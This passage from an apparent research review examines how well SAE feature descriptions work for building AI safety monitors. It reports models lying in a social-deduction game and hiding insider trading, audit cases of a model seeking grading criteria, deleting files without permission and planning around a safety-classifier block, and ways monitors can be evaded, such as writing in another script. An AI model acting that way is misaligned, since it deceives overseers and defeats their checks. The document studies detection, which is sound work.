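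The misses also reveal a problem with the descriptions. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the descriptions at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples. But the described concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of the sentence even though it did not contain the concept. For example, a feature described as "historical events" fired on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital.

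A developer who trusted the description would count those English and Russian firings as false alarms, and silence on the Serbian version as correct. The 30.1% therefore measures how often a feature changes its response when the meaning stays the same, not the share of relevant Serbian texts that a monitor would miss, and subtracting it from 100% does not give detector recall. Descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost the same gap between scripts (1.36 at layer 53), so a different explainer would not remove it.

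### One concept in several datasets

Translation changes a sentence's form but keeps its content. Examples of many concepts that matter for monitoring also differ in content from one setting to another. For instance, a lie about a bank balance and a lie about a test result have little in common except that both are lies.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a less alarming concept of this kind, which is whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, and SAEs with about 131,000 features at two of its layers. The five datasets were:

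- SQuAD, which has passages with questions about them
- IDK, which has shorter passages and questions in the same style
- BoolQ, which has passages with yes-or-no questions
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or an invented name

The single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions. Raw-activation probes trained on the same examples were right about 90% of the time.

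Both the features and the probe gave erratic results on the other datasets. At the later layer, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK. On questions about celebrities, the probe did badly and some features did considerably better. The SQuAD features did badly on BoolQ. Training the probe on a different sample of SQuAD questions barely changed its accuracy on SQuAD, but changed its results on unfamiliar datasets a lot. Performance was generally worse at the earlier layer.

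When the researchers searched within each dataset separately, they found features that were more than 80% accurate on that dataset, but these weren't the features that the search on SQuAD had found. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but did not improve on the best single feature on the other datasets. Repeating the search on BoolQ often made the results worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one type, made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example.

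The researchers used annotated data to choose features and did not test any descriptions. Their results still matter for descriptions. An explainer given examples of the best SQuAD feature firing on unanswerable questions could reasonably describe it as "unanswerable questions", and a developer would then expect the feature to work on all five datasets.

The five datasets may not all test the same concept. A question about an actor's age is answerable if the model remembers the age, whereas a SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. If these are different abilities, poor transfer between them doesn't mean the feature or the probe is flawed. But the English word "answerable" covers both, and the developer of a monitor has only that word to rely on.

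### Small changes to the input

Features can also stop firing after seemingly trivial changes to a prompt. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) made six kinds of change to 1,000 short English prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They ran the prompts through 27 SAEs from eight language models and compared the features that fired at the same word before and after each change.

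| Change | Example | Active features that went silent |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 13% |
| Punctuation added | A comma after "tickets" | 19% |
| Instruction added | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 45% |
| Unrelated sentence added in front | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 47% |
| Format marker added | "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Competing task added | A note about bicycles, with an instruction to ignore it | 49% |

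About as many features started firing as stopped. Added text has a large effect because a model's activation for a word depends on everything before it. Pythia's features responded especially strongly to added sentences. When Mei and Ma blocked Pythia from using the added text while it processed the original words, the response fell by more than 90%.

These percentages include every feature that fired, whatever it responds to. A feature for a text's opening sentence should stop firing when another sentence comes first, and a feature for the name "Maya" should stop firing when the name is "Olivia". The share of features for a text's subject that wrongly stop firing is probably lower. Features chosen for a task may also be more stable. When Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instruction before their SQuAD questions in five ways, neither the features nor the probe did much worse.

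Mei and Ma also trained two classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the changes, AUROC stayed above 0.90, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions flipped. Prompts that originally scored close to the threshold were the most likely to end up on the wrong side of it. Each classifier used hundreds of features, so some could stop activating without changing the decision, but a monitor built on one described feature lacks that redundancy.

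### Why rare features drop out

Paraphrasing seems to affect rare features more than common ones, at least in TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest values. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on its paraphrase. With K set to 128, features that fire at least half the time also fired on the paraphrase in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for rare features. On a larger set of texts, the figure for rare features was 47%.

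This happens because only the K highest-scoring features fire. A feature in 128th place stops firing altogether if a paraphrase slightly lowers its score or raises a competitor's. In one case, a rare feature in 128th place was 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the content of the sentence, it fell to 155th and stopped firing. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it dropped out 0.6% of the time.

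Raising K doesn't help, because the extra places go to features with low scores, many of which are close together. Raising K from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare features from 65% to 50%, averaged over three SAE sizes, while reconstruction improved. Tian and colleagues found the opposite in JumpReLU SAEs, where features missed less often if more of them could fire, possibly because each JumpReLU feature has its own threshold, so other features can't displace it.

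The problem varies between models. In comparable SAEs, rare features fired on at least 93% of paraphrases in a small Qwen model, but on only about 65% in Gemma 2 9B. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also changed the training to make features that fire on a text fire on its paraphrase too. This raised the rate in GPT-2 from 47% to 56% on the larger set of texts, but did not help in Gemma.

These numbers may not apply to monitors, because the researchers averaged the activations over each text before computing the features, whereas most monitors compute features token by token. Some rare features may respond to a particular wording, and a paraphrase should stop them from firing. But "rare" meant firing between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and the averages left out anything rarer. A feature for a specific hazard would probably fire far less often.

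### What a test set has to vary

A test should change everything except what the feature is described as responding to. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a particular word need not keep firing when the wording changes, while a grammatical feature should keep firing when the vocabulary changes. Features described as "the word 'alarm'" and "disabling safety devices" therefore need different tests. Translating a text into Serbian should stop the first from firing but not the second.

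For feature 4127, described as "disabling safety devices", the developer could start from matched pairs of texts, one that fits the description and one that nearly does, and vary them like this:

| What varies | Text that should make the feature fire | Near miss that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "She unplugged the smoke detector for good" | "She plugged the smoke detector back in" |
| Language and script | The same sentence in Russian, and in Serbian in both alphabets | The near miss in the same versions |
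| Surrounding text | The same sentence after an unrelated paragraph, or inside a block of code | The near miss in the same places |
| Source | A forum post, a repair manual and a court report about disabling devices | The same kinds of text about installing them |
| Kind of device | A machine guard, a server's audit log, a car's seat-belt warning | The same devices in normal use |

The near misses also have to be tested in every language, wording and dataset. Otherwise, a feature that fires on all Serbian text would appear to work in Serbian because its recall would be perfect.

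Evaluations need to report results separately for each language, wording and dataset, because an average hides failures in the less common ones. Suppose 95% of the relevant messages are in English, where the monitor catches 90%, and 5% are in Serbian, where it catches 40%. Its overall recall of 87.5% looks fine, but someone could often evade it by writing in Serbian, where it misses most of the relevant messages.

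Reporting results separately for each alphabet requires more texts. With 100 unrelated texts in each, a gap such as 25.6% versus 34.6% could easily be due to chance. Using the same sentences in both alphabets makes the comparison more precise, because differences in subject and difficulty cancel out.

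## Choosing features by their descriptions

A developer who wants to catch a model lying may have no examples of its lies to learn from. The developer could instead search the feature descriptions for "deception" and build a monitor from the matching features. Few researchers have tried this, and in the most direct attempt the features were mostly inactive while the model lied.

### From a search to a monitor

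Selection by description takes five steps:

1. Write down the concept in several ways, such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood".
2. Find the descriptions that match. A keyword search looks for the words themselves, and a similarity search also finds related meanings. A language model can instead read every description and answer yes or no.
3. Read some of the texts on which each matching feature fires, and drop the features that plainly respond to something else.
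4. Set a threshold for each feature that remains.
5. Combine the features into one verdict, for example by flagging a text when any of them exceeds its threshold.

None of these steps needs annotated examples. The developer can set each feature's threshold by running it on ordinary traffic and choosing the value that only 0.2% of messages exceed. Nearly all ordinary messages are harmless, so this fixes each feature's false-positive rate at about 0.2%, but it doesn't measure recall.

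Step 2 can let in a lot of irrelevant features, because an SAE has so many. Suppose 20 of 16,384 features respond to deception. A language model reads all the descriptions, accepts 18 of the 20, and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. That 1% is about 164 features, so only about one in ten of the accepted features responds to deception. The search also misses any useful feature whose description uses words the developer didn't think of.

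### Letting any feature raise the alarm

Flagging a text when any feature fires is the natural rule for someone without annotated data, since it needs no weights. But every extra feature brings its own false alarms. If each of k features fires on a share f of harmless messages, independently of the others, then the share of harmless messages that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a classifier flags a text when any one of 20 features fires, and each feature has an independent false-positive rate of 0.2%, the classifier's false-positive rate is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 3.9%. The next table compares this rule with a stricter one that requires two features to fire.

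| Features | Harmless messages flagged if any feature fires | Harmless messages flagged if at least two fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | – |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 1.7% |

Real features aren't independent, but for the any-of-them rule, the 3.9% total that assumes independence is already close to the worst case. If no two of the 20 features ever fired on the same harmless message, the total would be 4.0%. It falls far below 3.9% only if the features tend to fire on the same messages. When harmful messages are rare, even a 1% total produces many false alarms relative to the number of harmful messages.

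Recall depends heavily on whether the features fire independently. Suppose each of the 20 features fires on 10% of harmful messages. If they fire independently, at least one fires on 88% of harmful messages, which is why the rule is attractive. If they all fire on the same 10%, the monitor still misses 90%. Requiring two features to fire would lower the 88% to 61%. It would reduce recall more if the concept has split into features that each cover a different part, because then only one of them may fire on any given message. A feature chosen because of a wrong description adds false alarms without catching any harmful messages.

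The developer could give the better features more weight, but needs annotated data to find out which ones those are.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features described as deception fire when a model deceives. They needed lies that couldn't be mistaken for errors, so they adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide their loyalties. The model receives an invented transcript of a game already in its sixth round. It is the Fascist Leader, and the other players have nominated it for president. If it wins the vote, its side immediately wins the game. Two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon liars. The model then has to give a speech.

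The prompt states the model's role, so a false answer is a lie unless the model has lost track of the game, as some of the smallest models did. Some models wrote out their reasoning before the speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it could lie because the system had no way to check.

All 38 models lied at least once. They had between 2 and 30 attempts each, and the prompt began by telling them to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the result is weak evidence of how often models lie unprompted. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied every time. All six models tested with parties called Snails and Slugs also lied at least once, so politics wasn't the cause. The varying number of attempts and the ruthless prompt matter less for testing a detector than for studying honesty, because the test only requires some real lies.

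The researchers then used keywords like those in step 1 to search the feature descriptions for an SAE of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. Four of the matching features, described as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts", did not fire in most of the lies. Only a feature described as "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

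The same thing happened with transcripts from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stockbroker, traded on inside information and hid this from its managers. However, Gemma was only reading another model's deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many transcripts they checked or how often each feature fired. They also had no honest speeches for comparison, which makes the one success hard to interpret. The game's title, roles and rules all involve secrecy, so a secrecy feature might fire just as reliably when the model tells the truth. One way to check would be to have the model play a Liberal in the same game and truthfully say "I am a Liberal". A feature that detects lying should not fire then.

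### Turning the deception features down

If these features helped produce the lies, suppressing them should make the model more honest. The researchers tried this on Llama 3.3 70B with a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that adjusts each feature on a scale from −1 to +1. They chose more than 100 features by hand, including ones described as deception, lying, scheming and identity. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, but turning a deception feature all the way down never produced an honest answer.

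There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent. Turning up a feature described as "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, an effect its description doesn't suggest. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest, so at least one description did identify a feature that had some influence on lying. Changing identity features often made the model repeat phrases such as "I am".

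The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers conclude that the deception features seldom fired during the lies in either model, and suppressing a feature that isn't firing changes nothing. A feature could also detect lies well even if suppressing it had no effect on them.

### Insider trading without descriptions

In the other half of the study, the researchers ignored the descriptions. They built 149 prompts from the stockbroker experiment and sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses by whether it made the illegal trade, found the trade but did not carry it out, or refused. Most responses were refusals. The researchers then computed SAE features for two sizes of Llama and drew maps that place similar sets of feature values close together. On both maps, the trades and the refusals formed separate clusters.

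To find the features responsible, they ranked them by the difference in average value between the two groups. The top four for the smaller model had these descriptions:

- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
- "Trade execution code patterns"

Searching the descriptions for "deception" would not have found any of these features, but they may not detect deception either. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about trading. If the features came partly from the responses, "Trade execution code patterns" would separate the groups because one group contains trade orders, and a keyword search could find those too.

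The maps are also weak evidence for a classifier. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features will differ between the groups by chance, and the study doesn't report accuracy on new prompts. Above all, the researchers never fitted a probe to the lies in the game. They tested descriptions on one task and annotated data on another, so the difference in results may come from the tasks. Lying about a secret role could be harder to detect than illegal trading, whatever the method.

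### Wrong descriptions or the wrong concept

The features may have stayed silent because their descriptions were wrong, and "deception and betrayal" was a poor guess at something much narrower. Or the descriptions may have been right about texts that discuss deception, and the mistake was to expect these features to fire when a model deceives. Explainers mostly work from web pages, news and fiction, where a passage about deception is likely to contain words such as "lied" or "betrayed". The sentence "I am a Liberal" contains no such word, and is a lie only because of the roles assigned earlier.

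One test would be to run the same features on a novel's account of a betrayal. If they fire, that would suggest they track talk about deception, and if they don't, that their descriptions are wrong. The game's rules also discuss lying and deception, so features for such talk should fire somewhere in the prompt. The study doesn't break its results down by token, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

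The remedy depends on whether the SAE has learned a feature for the act of lying. If it has learned only features for discussing lying, a better explainer can't add the missing one. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that lying may be spread across many features, in which case no single description would be enough.

An older experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet shows that a useful feature can have an unexpected description. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it can't do this. They looked at which features fired just before the untrue answer, rather than searching for "deception", and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they forced this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. They used a single prompt and did not test how often the feature fires on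 honest answers. In the same model, forcing up a feature for secrecy made Claude plan to lie to the user, so features with apt descriptions can also influence lying in some models.

### Described features in Anthropic's audits

By 2026, Anthropic was using described features to audit its own models. In February, it experimented with SAE features as a practical tool for investigating behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release. It used features much more in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to look for problems in transcripts from the later stages of training.

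The audit began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and used them to find the features. Anthropic did not choose these features by searching their descriptions. The team then added some features that had stood out when they read individual transcripts.

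Anthropic recorded the highest value each feature reached in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of values on a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the team removed groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing a story in which a character acted on it. People then read the most worrying groups.

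That clean-up step is relevant to the silent features in the game. Anthropic chose its features with contrasting texts, but the features still fired on talk about a concept often enough that someone had to filter those cases out. A monitor that blocked messages automatically would need another way to filter them.

The audit did find behaviour worth reading about:

| What the model did | Description of the feature that fired |
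|---|---|
| Searched the file system for the grading criteria, and found them | "strategic manipulation" |
| Ran shell commands through an application finder after its own tools fell short | "security bypass" and "snooping and stealthy investigation" |
| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" |

Anthropic presents these as case studies and doesn't report how many bad transcripts the features missed or how many flagged transcripts were innocent. A 1% threshold for each feature also produces many false flags when there are many features. With 20 independent features, it would flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts. That rate can be acceptable in an audit of sampled transcripts, where Claude does the first reading, but hardly in a system that blocks users.

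One case suggests that some features respond to an act that the text never mentions. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting. While it wrote out this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these.

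Someone who read only the descriptions "policy violation" and "secrecy" might still have assumed that the model had bad intent. Anthropic checked the descriptions with a second tool, which turns a whole activation into text, and its output indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting round a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

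Anthropic did select features by their descriptions in a related investigation of why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It used steering to test a large set of candidates, including SAE features whose interpretations seemed relevant. The directions with reliable effects concerned emotions and carefulness. Steering the model to be more "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased destructive actions, while steering it to be more "cautious" or "perfectionist" reduced them.

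Steering a feature could also have the opposite effect from what its description suggests. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials that it did not have. Turning up a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model more likely to stop and refuse. Turning it down also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suspects that such features represent both an act and disapproval of it. This need not be a problem for a detector, since the feature did fire during the search, but it makes steering a confusing way to check a description.

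Anthropic ran these analyses on earlier versions of Mythos Preview. It found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so developers of later models can't assume that a feature keeps its role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again includes an analysis of the model's internals.

### A library of safety features

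A developer could avoid many bad matches by searching only among features that have already passed a test on annotated data. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, built a library of such features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The library contains 1,758 features with descriptions, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror.

The researchers first collected texts that contain a concept and had a language model rewrite each one without it, changing as little else as possible. For instance, "Terrorist organizations have taken over an abandoned military camp" became "Enemy forces have taken over an abandoned military camp". They used the resulting 10,000 pairs to measure each feature's precision and recall as a detector.

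A feature entered the library only if its precision was above 75% and its recall above 20% on one of more than 70 categories. A feature that fires on 30 of 100 originals and 8 of their rewritten versions would pass, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 30%. The researchers set the recall requirement low because a single feature usually covers only part of a category.

Neither figure would hold on live traffic. Half of the test texts are harmful, which inflates precision, but the rewritten texts resemble harmful ones much more than ordinary messages do, which lowers it.

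An explainer wrote descriptions only for the features that passed. It worked from 200,000 texts, a quarter of them risky, so it had far more relevant material than an ordinary web corpus would provide. The researchers tested the descriptions by simulation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the explainer, the average correlation was 0.33, and 80% of descriptions scored above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for interpretability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.29 and QwQ-32B averaged 0.19. The researchers also had the scorer judge whole segments of a text instead of single tokens, which cut the cost by 55%. The two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.8.

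Whether a search finds anything at all can depend on the SAE. The researchers trained several TopK SAEs on one component of a middle layer and counted the safety features in each:

| Features allowed to fire per token (K) | Safety features found | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0 | – |

The SAE with K set to 2,000 had the lowest reconstruction error but no safety features that met the standard. A developer who chose it for its low error would have found no suitable features for a safety classifier.

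To check how the features behave, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites. One feature, described as responding to adult or sexually suggestive content, fired on most of them. It barely fired on ordinary websites or on most invented addresses that only looked pornographic. Two others responded more to the form of an address. The description of one mentions number codes, website structure and programming syntax, so false alarms on code are to be expected. All three features hardly fired on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classed it as an adult site. In another example, features for child sexual exploitation fired weakly or not at all on a harmful request in Hindi, which the model failed to refuse.

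These are only illustrations. The researchers didn't combine the features into a detector and measure its misses and false alarms on new texts. The library also has no section on deception, which they list among the subjects for future work.

### Having a language model read the descriptions

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to read the feature descriptions, because reading thousands of them is tedious. Their method, SAILS, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while changing only a small fraction of its weights. SAILS first picks the features whose average values differ most between safe and unsafe responses, and uses their directions to guide the training.

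The language model comes in afterwards. It receives the Neuronpedia description of each feature and decides whether the feature relates to AI safety. The prompt suggests harmful content, deception, privacy, dangerous advice, manipulation, bias, refusals and moral judgement, and adds that the list isn't complete. Here are some of the features that the researchers present as relevant to safety:

- "Moral judgments and ethical considerations"
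- "Personal and identifiable information"
- "Governance and ethics in research"
- "Data privacy and user consent"
- "Legal considerations and regulations"

All of these relate to safety in a broad sense, but none would make a sensible detector of dangerous requests. A monitor built on them would flag text about privacy policies and ethics committees. The prompt was about the subject of a description, but a developer needs to know whether text that activates the feature is likely to be dangerous. That is harder to judge, and a short description may not contain enough information to do it.

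The paper does not compare the language model's decisions with human ones. Its main results can't validate those decisions either, because the published algorithm builds its directions from the differences in feature values and does not use descriptions. In those results, SAILS raised the share of safe responses from Gemma 2 9B to 99.6%, compared with 92.4% for a standard method that changes about as many weights.

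As a separate check, the researchers scaled 50 safety features up or down together while Gemma 2 2B answered harmful prompts. Raising the features to two and a half times their normal values lowered the average toxicity score from 0.42 to 0.28, and turning them down raised it. So the group affects how the model responds, but the test can't show which of the 50 descriptions are right, and the researchers didn't compare the group with 50 randomly chosen features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions are often too broad.

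### No direct comparison yet

No published study seems to have compared features chosen by description with features chosen from annotated data, using the same SAE, task and test texts. *The Secret Agenda* comes closest, but it changed the task along with the method. The older comparison of described and random GPT-2 neurons isn't such a test either, because both sets relied on a probe fitted to annotated data.

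Anthropic and the Safe-SAIL team both wanted features for particular dangers, and both selected them using software-generated pairs of texts. A language model can often write examples of rare dangers, which weakens the best argument for relying on descriptions alone, that nobody has such examples. The generated examples may not resemble real ones, especially for deception, where a lie written as an example may be much more obvious than one a model tells to reach a goal.

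Searching the descriptions can still supply candidates, and very few examples are needed to identify the worst of them. A feature with a recall of 14% or more would have less than a 5% chance of activating on none of 20 randomly chosen lies.

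## Choosing features from annotated data and reading their descriptions afterwards

A developer with annotated data can use it to choose the features and read their descriptions later. The descriptions can help to remove features that nobody can explain, or to check a finished classifier for signals it shouldn't rely on.

### Ranking features

The simplest methods score each feature separately and keep the best. The difference in means is the feature's average value on harmful examples minus its average on harmless ones. The firing-rate difference ignores how strongly the feature fires and looks only at how often:

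Δ = P(fires given harmful) − P(fires given harmless)

Mutual information measures how much it helps to know whether the feature fired when guessing whether a text is harmful:

I = Σ P(f, y) log₂ [P(f, y) / (P(f) P(y))]

Here f is whether the feature fires, y is whether the text is harmful, and the sum covers the four combinations. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, I runs from 0 bits for a useless feature to 1 bit for a perfect one.

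The next table applies all three to invented features, tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

| Feature | Fires on harmful | Fires on harmless | Value when it fires | Difference in means | Firing-rate difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 30 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 2 | −1.6 | −0.80 | 0.53 |

Each method ranks a different feature first. B fires on few texts but very strongly, which gives it the largest difference in means. C has the highest mutual information because it is a good indicator that a text is harmless. A classifier can use C by giving it a negative weight, but a monitor that flags every text on which C fires would flag 90% of the harmless texts.

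Because these methods score features one at a time, the top ten may be ten near-copies of the same feature. An L1 penalty avoids this by choosing features together. It fits a logistic regression by minimising

(error on the annotated data) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

A feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty on that weight. If two features fire on nearly the same texts, the penalty tends to keep the slightly better one and drop the other. A reader of the surviving descriptions therefore can't conclude that the dropped features are irrelevant.

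### A toxicity detector without descriptions

Firing-rate differences alone can produce a working detector. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released SAEs for seven of its models and used two of them, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, the team recorded which features fired anywhere in each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. It then kept up to ten features, all from one layer, whose firing rates differed most between the two sets. The detector flags a text if any of these features fires on any token. It has no weights to train, and building it doesn't require reading feature descriptions.

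The best layer of each model gave an F1 score above 0.90 on 1,000 new English texts, half of them toxic, and using more than a few features helped little. The team picked the best layer from the test results, which slightly inflates these scores. But the layer whose top feature had the largest firing-rate difference was usually the best or close to it, so a developer could choose a layer without test results. Precision would be lower on live traffic, where far fewer than half of the texts are toxic.

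The detector kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the original data, or about 400 texts per language. Features chosen from English examples also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The team did not compare its detector with a raw-activation probe or a list of swear words, so the results don't show whether toxicity detection needs an SAE.

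*Qwen-Scope* does use descriptions for a different task, writing new examples for safety training. One language model judges from each description whether the feature is relevant to safety, and another writes prompts to match the description. The team keeps a prompt only if the feature fires on it. This filter stops a wrong description from producing useless training examples, but it would be wrong for building a monitor's test set because it discards every prompt the feature misses.

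### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

A feature can rank highly without influencing what the model does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point for SAE features. Differences in means, correlations, rank tests and probe weights all come from the activations and outputs that ordinary prompts produce. Changing a feature can move an activation in a direction in which activations never vary across those prompts, so the prompts provide no evidence of how the model will respond. Two models could give the same outputs on every prompt in the sample and respond in opposite ways to the same change.

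The researchers tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs. In one example, which they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%.

They also tried to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the model's score for an answer. A linear probe's weights predicted the direction correctly in 17% to 35% of cases. The model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, was correct in 91% to 97%. The probe can do worse than chance because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier ones.

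This is a smaller problem for a monitor, which only reads features, than for steering. A feature's effect on an SAE probe's score is also known exactly, since it is the feature's weight multiplied by its value. But the result limits what a reader can infer from the descriptions. Even if the top-ranked feature is accurately described as "intent to deceive", the ranking shows only that the feature fires more on lies, not that it made the model lie.

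### Learning from harmless text only

All these methods need harmful examples, which may not cover the next kind of attack. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector from harmless text alone. It flags whatever looks unusual:

1. Run about 206,000 harmless examples through the model and compute the SAE features at the last token of each reply.
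2. Group the examples into clusters with similar feature values.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often across all the examples, typically 1% to 2% of the total.
4. For a new text, find the nearest cluster and measure how far the text is from the cluster's average.

If zⱼ is the value of a kept feature and μⱼ is its average in that cluster, the score is

s = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

and the detector flags the text if s exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language, and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also trained a raw-activation probe on harmful and harmless examples for reference.

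| Model | AUROC, harmless data only | AUROC, raw-activation probe | Recall at 5% false positives, harmless data only | Recall at 5% false positives, raw-activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 68% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.993 | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.990 | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.983 | 26% | 94% |
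| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.982 | 29% | 88% |

The AUROC figures are good for a detector that has never seen a harmful example, but the recall figures are much less encouraging. Gemma's detector would miss about three quarters of the harmful texts even with a threshold that flags one harmless text in 20. A version that learns a separate set of features for each cluster raises Gemma's recall to 64%.

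The SAE contributes little to the average result. On the five larger models, the simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.904, while a standard statistical method that fits overlapping bell curves to raw activations averaged 0.903. Restricting the detector to common features made a large difference only for the two largest models, where it raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 and from 0.77 to 0.86. In safety work, this restriction would also exclude a feature that fires only on requests for a particular weapon, because that feature never fires on harmless text.

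The detector cannot distinguish unfamiliar text from dangerous text. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the original data, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the harmless texts tended to score higher than the harmful ones. The researchers raised AUROC to at least 0.96 for every model by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the new harmless ones. However, the repaired detector is no longer built from harmless data alone, and its harmful examples came from the same sources as the test texts, so the repair may work less well against a new kind of attack.

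### Keeping only well-described features

Dugan and colleagues wanted every feature in their detector of machine-written text to have a reliable description, so they tested the descriptions before training the classifier. They computed 16,384 features at each of four layers of Gemma 2 2B and recorded each feature's highest value in each document. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then described each feature from ten documents covering its full range of values, including documents on which it did not fire.

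To test a description, the same model read 50 documents and used the description to predict each one's band of values. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands, a variation on the simulation score. The researchers kept features that scored above 0.7 and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. After each training step, the program moved every weight 0.003 closer to zero, so a feature stayed in the classifier only if fitting the data kept moving its weight away from zero. They chose the penalty strength so that a typical document would have 30 to 100 active features with non-zero weights, few enough for a person to read through.

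They trained on COLING, a collection of texts by people and 41 language models, with 610,000 English documents in its training set. They tried SAEs as released, SAEs tuned to reconstruct Gemma's activations on COLING texts, and SAEs tuned on a copy of Gemma that they had first fine-tuned to detect machine-written text. These are the results on the COLING test set, which differs from the training data:

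| Classifier | AUROC, all features | AUROC, well-described features | Recall at 5% false positives, all features | Recall at 5% false positives, well-described features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs as released | 0.942 | 0.882 | 82% | 61% |
| SAEs tuned on COLING texts | 0.959 | 0.953 | 89% | 89% |
| SAEs tuned on the fine-tuned detector | 0.831 | 0.824 | 48% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned detector without an SAE | 0.856 | – | 53% | – |

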